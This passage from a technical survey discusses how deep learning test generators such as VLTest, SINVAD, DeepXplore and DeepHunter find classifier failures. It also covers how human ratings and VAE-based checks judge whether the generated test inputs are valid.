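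The made-up classifier illustrates this bias. Suppose one word has the numbers (0.6, −0.8) and another has (−0.6, 0.6). Their scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the classifier labels both "positive". An equal mixture of the two has the numbers (0, −0.1) and a score of −0.1, so the classifier labels it "negative", and the search finds a failure that neither word causes.

Lowering the temperature τ moves the weights closer to 0 and 1, so rounding changes them less. But with two candidate words, the derivative contains the factor p₁p₂/τ, which is close to zero once one word has nearly all the weight. This makes it hard for the search to leave that word. A mixture over the whole vocabulary can also take too much memory, because it needs a weight for every word at every position.

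Sampling avoids mixtures altogether. The program draws a real option *c* according to the probabilities pⱼ, runs the model, and estimates the gradient with respect to aⱼ (taking τ = 1) as

L(c) · (1[c = j] − pⱼ)

where 1[c = j] is 1 if the program drew option *j* and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many draws, this equals the true gradient of the expected loss. It doesn't require the model's derivatives, and every input it tests is a real sentence or picture.

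However, the individual estimates vary a lot. Suppose "decent" and "fine" each have a probability of one half, and their losses are 0.341 and 0.513, as in the table. The estimate for "fine" is 0.257 when the program draws "fine" and −0.171 when it draws "decent". The average is 0.043, but the standard deviation is about 0.21, five times as large. Reducing the standard error to half the average takes about 100 draws, whereas running the model once on each word is enough to compare them directly. Subtracting the average loss of 0.427 before multiplying removes all the noise in this two-word case, but not when there are many options. Sampling is more useful when a test combines too many choices for the tester to try them all, and when a few choices have consistently large effects.

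A simpler approach is to rank the replacements by gradient and run the model on a shortlist. If 20 words each have 30 substitutes left after the filter, there are 600 possible single replacements. Ranking them takes one backward pass, and finding the worst of the top 20 takes 20 forward passes. This would have corrected the order of "decent" and "fine". It can still miss the worst replacement if the gradient ranks it 21st or lower. Testing another 20 replacements at random would show whether the ranking does better than chance.

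A strict filter may leave so few options that ranking them is unnecessary. If only 30 replacements remain, the tester can run the model on all of them, and a gradient saves little computation. Gradients are most useful for long lists in which most options produce a usable test, such as all possible character changes.

Varied substitutions can also find many failures without any guidance from the model. VLTest represents a picture as a 32 by 32 grid of discrete codes and makes new pictures by replacing the 15 most common codes with others, in a fixed order that mixes small and large changes. It makes new texts by paraphrasing the sentence and then replacing individual words. Duan and colleagues compared VLTest with two methods that use the model's scores to guide their search. One was a version of SINVAD that searched the same kind of picture codes. The other was TextFooler, which measures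 how much each word matters by deleting it and then tries synonyms.

With the same filters and at most 1,000 model runs per seed, VLTest found 1.8 to 2.1 times as many failures as SINVAD for pictures and 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as TextFooler for text. It also found at least one failure on more seeds, 75.7% against 63.4% for pictures and 71.0% against 56.7% for text. TextFooler ran out of synonyms on some seeds, but VLTest still found more failures per model run. A fairer test of guidance would use the model's scores to search VLTest's own list of replacements.

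## Human and automatic checks of whether generated tests are valid

A tool that reports more failures is better only if those failures are real mistakes by the model. If a tester rotates a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees and the classifier outputs 9, the classifier is right, because the image now shows a 9. A tester who reuses the seed's label, 6, will wrongly count this as a failure.

A search for the highest loss can select an invalid test over a valid one. Suppose an image of a 6 is rotated by 180 degrees, so that it now shows a 9. The classifier correctly answers "9" and gives "6" a probability of only 0.0005, so the loss for the old label is −ln 0.0005 = 7.6. At 40 degrees the image still clearly shows a 6, but the classifier wrongly answers "5" and gives "6" a probability of 0.35, for a loss of only 1.05. The search therefore returns the 180-degree image and misses the real mistake.

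As a model improves, a larger share of the failures that tests find are false. Suppose the correct label changes at 2% of the allowed settings and the model makes real mistakes at another 1%. Two thirds of the failures found by random draws are then false. If training reduces the real mistakes to 0.1%, about 95% are false, and a search for the highest loss may return almost only false failures. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, cite a consistent result from their earlier experiment, in which pictures that made a high-quality model fail were more likely to be invalid than pictures that made a poor one fail.

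### Leaving the domain and changing the label

A valid test input belongs to the model's intended domain and has a known correct answer. A 6 rotated by 90 degrees may not look like any digit, in which case it is outside the domain and the tester should discard it. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is still in the domain, but it can serve as a test only if someone relabels it as a 9.

Ordinary programs often check their inputs. For example, a square-root function can reject a negative number. But an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will still output an animal label, so the tester has to check whether inputs are valid.

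Riccio and Tonella use "valid" to mean only that an input belongs to the domain, which requires that a person can confidently give it a label from that domain. A valid image needn't be realistic, since an edited photograph of a dog can look very odd and still be recognisable as a dog.

### Ratings by people

Riccio and Tonella had 220 people on a crowdsourcing platform rate pictures from five tools. Each tool had to make a classifier fail on seeds of a single class. The class was the digit 5 for handwritten digits and house numbers, and "pizza" for ImageNet. For handwritten digits and house numbers, raters chose the digit they saw or answered that the picture showed no handwritten digit or house number. For ImageNet, they chose between the expected class, the classifier's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. Two people rated each picture, and Riccio and Tonella dropped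 any picture whose raters disagreed about its validity.

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, while SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers of a generative model. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control its curves and converts the drawing back into pixels. In the table, the first number is the percentage of pictures in the domain, and the second is the percentage of those that kept the seed's label.

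| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81; 92 | 77; 79 | 90; 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100; 99 | 96; 50 | 100; 95 |
| SINVAD | 100; 58 | 90; 9 | 60; 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99; 54 | 81; 46 | 100; 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100; 93 | 61; 9 | not tested |

The generative tools nearly always produced recognisable handwritten digits, but almost half of those digits were no longer the original 5. On house numbers, only about 8% of SINVAD's reported failures (9% of 90%) were real mistakes. The pixel tools preserved the label more often on handwritten digits, though DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some images almost completely white or black.

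The house-number results are harder to interpret. DLFuzz adds slight noise, which should rarely turn a 5 into another digit, yet only half of its pictures kept their label. The photographs are small and often blurred, so the raters may have misread some of the seeds themselves. Ratings of unaltered house numbers would show how often this happens, but the published rates don't include any. The rates also exclude the house numbers on which the two raters disagreed, about a quarter of the total. This probably makes the tools look better, since those pictures are likely to be the least clear.

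The ImageNet figures are based on 20 images per tool, and SINVAD's figure counts only the ten on which the raters agreed. Still, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations both used a BigGAN generator for ImageNet, so the generator alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 60% and 100%. Riccio and Tonella attribute the gap to how the tools search, since Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training and SINVAD doesn't.

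None of the five tools rotates a picture or adds fog, so these rates don't apply to such transformations. Whether a picture transformed in these ways is a valid test depends mostly on the range the tester allows.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, asked people about SINVAD's pictures in a different way. They recruited about 300 raters for handwritten digits and about as many for letters. For each of 100 seeds per data set, they used SINVAD and two pixel-level methods to make pictures near the classifier's decision boundary. The raters scored from 1 to 5 how much each picture resembled the seed's class and how much it resembled the rival class. Kang and colleagues then computed

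confusion = 5 − |score for the rival class − score for the seed's class|

A clear 7 that scores 5 as a "7" and 1 as a "9" has a confusion of 1, and a picture that scores 3 as both has a confusion of 5. Of the four versions compared, including the unaltered seed, SINVAD's was the most confusing for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters.

Static would also be confusing, because it would score 1 for both classes. Kang and colleagues therefore added the two scores. Static would total 2, while a clear 7 and an even mixture of 7 and 9 would both total 6. The totals for SINVAD's pictures averaged 6.12 for digits and 6.55 for letters, close to the 6.24 and 6.44 for real pictures.

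Kang and colleagues regard the confusion as a success, because a search limited to realistic pictures should fool a good classifier only with pictures that people also find ambiguous. But the confusion is a drawback for a tester who is counting mistakes.

The best generator may depend on the data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on five classification tasks, with 364 human evaluations. VAEs were enough for handwritten digits, but diffusion models produced more valid failures on complex data such as ImageNet.

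### Checking pictures with a model of the data

Human ratings are too slow for a search that makes thousands of pictures. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, proposed an automatic check, which works as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the same data as the tested model.
2. Encode each new picture, decode it, and compute how probable the original picture is given the decoder's output.
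3. Reject the picture if this probability is below a threshold.

The threshold for handwritten digits was the value that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing. With this threshold, the check wrongly rejected less than 2% of the digits and wrongly accepted less than 2% of the clothing pictures. On average, it rejected 42% of the tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, including every test from DeepConcolic, a tool that solves for inputs that activate chosen units.

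How many tests an automatic check rejected depended on the generative model it used. For three of four digit classifiers, the VAE-based check rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images, and for the fourth it rejected less than 1%. A check based on PixelCNN++, another generative model, rejected all of them. But Riccio and Tonella's human raters recognised every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed, so both checks probably reject many usable tests.

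Riccio and Tonella compared human ratings with this VAE check and with SelfOracle, which rejects pictures that a VAE reconstructs poorly. They report an average agreement of 78% and call this a good match. However, most of the pictures were valid, so a check that accepted every picture would have averaged about 88%.

| Check | Rejected, of 819 pictures that people accepted | Rejected, of 95 pictures that people rejected |
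|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues' VAE | 216 | 40 |
| SelfOracle | 107 | 29 |

All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house-number pictures from DeepJanus, and it rejected all but one of the house-number pictures from that tool. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, both checks accepted all 18 pictures that people rejected and rejected most of those that people accepted. Some of the 18 were probably nearly blank, and blank pictures may be easy for a VAE to reconstruct.

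The automatic checks measure how closely a picture resembles the training data, so they may reject valid pictures that are unusual. Handwritten digits in the MNIST data set have a pure black background, so faint grey noise makes a digit unusual even when it is still easy to read. Pictures of rare conditions may also be rejected. If night pictures make up 0.5% of a data set, a threshold that rejects only 1% of that set could reject every night picture.

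The checks can also be too lenient. On ImageNet, both accepted every picture, including some that people found meaningless. The data set is so varied that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost anything. Neither check uses the label, so a 6 that has become a well-drawn 9 will pass.

A tester can build the check into the search instead of applying it afterwards. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective:

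new objective = old objective + λ · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability from step 2 and λ sets its weight. The search follows the gradient of the sum, which helps it keep the picture familiar as well as find failures. This gave 5.6 times as many valid tests on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers, and cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE was used to guide the search and to check its results. The search may have found pictures that the VAE wrongly accepts, just as it finds pictures that the tested model gets wrong, so people should have rated these pictures too.

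Dola and colleagues also found support for the criticism that neuron coverage rewards unnatural pictures. On one small digit classifier, 100 valid DeepXplore tests reached 69.2% coverage, and adding 100 invalid ones raised it to 80.8%.

Later checks use more information. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a method that combines a generative model of the picture's features with a pixel-level measure of visual quality. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning, so the check learns from people's labels on selected examples. This is a sensible compromise when people can't rate every picture, because it adds human judgement that a model of the training data lacks.

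### Setting limits from human performance

If people can still recognise an object after a transformation, it seems fair to expect the same of the model. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, proposes using this standard to set the transformation's allowed range. The tester writes the transformation as a formula and searches for the strongest setting that doesn't affect human perception. The tester also lists which outputs should stay the same and which should change. For example, if an object moves to the left, a detector should give it the same label but move its bounding box.

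Hu and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv4 on one driving photograph, using a formula instead of people to estimate whether a viewer would notice a distortion. The formula set the limit for random noise at a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed before.

That limit seems too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 is a standard deviation of 0.26, or 66 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Most people would notice that much noise. The failure at a variance of 0.001 involved noise with a standard deviation of only about 8 levels, so it may still be a fair test. Even so, the example is a good reason to measure human performance directly.

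To set a limit on how strongly a transformation may alter a picture, a tester could show people pictures at several strengths and record how often they name the object correctly. Suppose they are right on 98% of unaltered pictures, 97% at 20 degrees of rotation, 95% at 40 and 80% at 60. A tester who accepts a loss of 3 percentage points would set the limit at 40 degrees. With 200 independent ratings at that angle, the 95% figure would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so a reliable limit needs several hundred ratings per setting.

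The limit may also need to differ between classes. An 8 turned by 180 degrees is still an 8, while a 6 becomes a 9, and an average over all ten digits would hide the difference.

### Four generators on three data sets

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD on the failures they reveal, the naturalness and diversity of their inputs, and their computational efficiency. DeepHunter changes pixels, brightness and geometry, guided by coverage. DeepFault identifies units that are often active when the model fails and changes the image to activate them. AdvGAN trains a network to produce, in a single pass, small changes that cause the model to make errors.

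Mzoughi and colleagues used a different classifier for each data set, with ten groups of 100 seeds that the classifier had classified correctly. In the table, "seeds failed" is the share of seeds for which the tool found at least one failure. Distance is LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to estimate how different two pictures look, and they treat pictures with a low distance as natural. Spread, their measure of diversity, is the standard deviation of the size of the changes.

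| Data set | Tool | Seeds failed | Distance | Spread | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.15 |
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.18 |
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89.0% | 0.29 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0% | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
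| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3% | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 743 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 540 |

Every test SINVAD generated for ImageNet made the model fail, but only because the pictures were invalid, such as plain black ones. Its VAE could not handle ImageNet's larger photographs. A tester who compared tools only by failure rate would have chosen SINVAD, although it was the only one that didn't work on this dataset.

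Mzoughi and colleagues report that tools that find more failures tend to generate less natural images. DeepFault fits this pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where it found the most failures of the tools that worked and generated the images furthest from the seeds. But on MNIST, AdvGAN found the most failures and stayed closest to the seeds, and on CIFAR-10, SINVAD found the fewest failures even though its images were far from the seeds.

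Running time followed a more consistent pattern, with every tool taking longer on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and longest on ImageNet. From MNIST to ImageNet, AdvGAN's time rose about fourfold and DeepHunter's about 500-fold. DeepFault was the fastest tool on the two smaller data sets and AdvGAN was the fastest on ImageNet, so timings on MNIST's handwritten digits are a poor guide to timings on ImageNet's larger photographs. The classifier also changed with the data set, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

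The naturalness scores need particular caution because no people rated the pictures. LPIPS measures distance from the seed, so it may give a photograph taken at a new angle a worse score than a faint pattern that no camera would produce. The diversity measure has a similar weakness, because ten very different changes of equal size have a spread of zero.

### Whether a valid failure would occur in use

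People can recognise a picture and agree on its label even if nothing like it will ever reach the model. For a set of conditions that don't overlap, the failure rate in use is

failure rate = Σ over conditions · (how often the condition occurs) · (how often the model fails in it)

Suppose a model always fails when the camera tilts by more than 25 degrees, which happens in one picture in 10,000. It also fails on 5% of foggy pictures, which make up 2% of all pictures. The tilt causes one failure per 10,000 pictures and the fog causes ten, but a search for the worst case would probably report the tilt first.

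The rating studies and automatic checks don't measure how often an input would occur in use. A VAE estimates how common a picture is in the training data, which may differ greatly from the inputs the model receives in use. For rotation or fog, a tester can often estimate the frequency from camera records or weather statistics, because the parameters describe something measurable. It is much harder to estimate how often a particular change in a generative model's latent code would occur. Riccio and Tonella make a similar point about pixel-level changes, which they consider more relevant to security, where an attacker may create the rare input deliberately, than to testing ordinary use.
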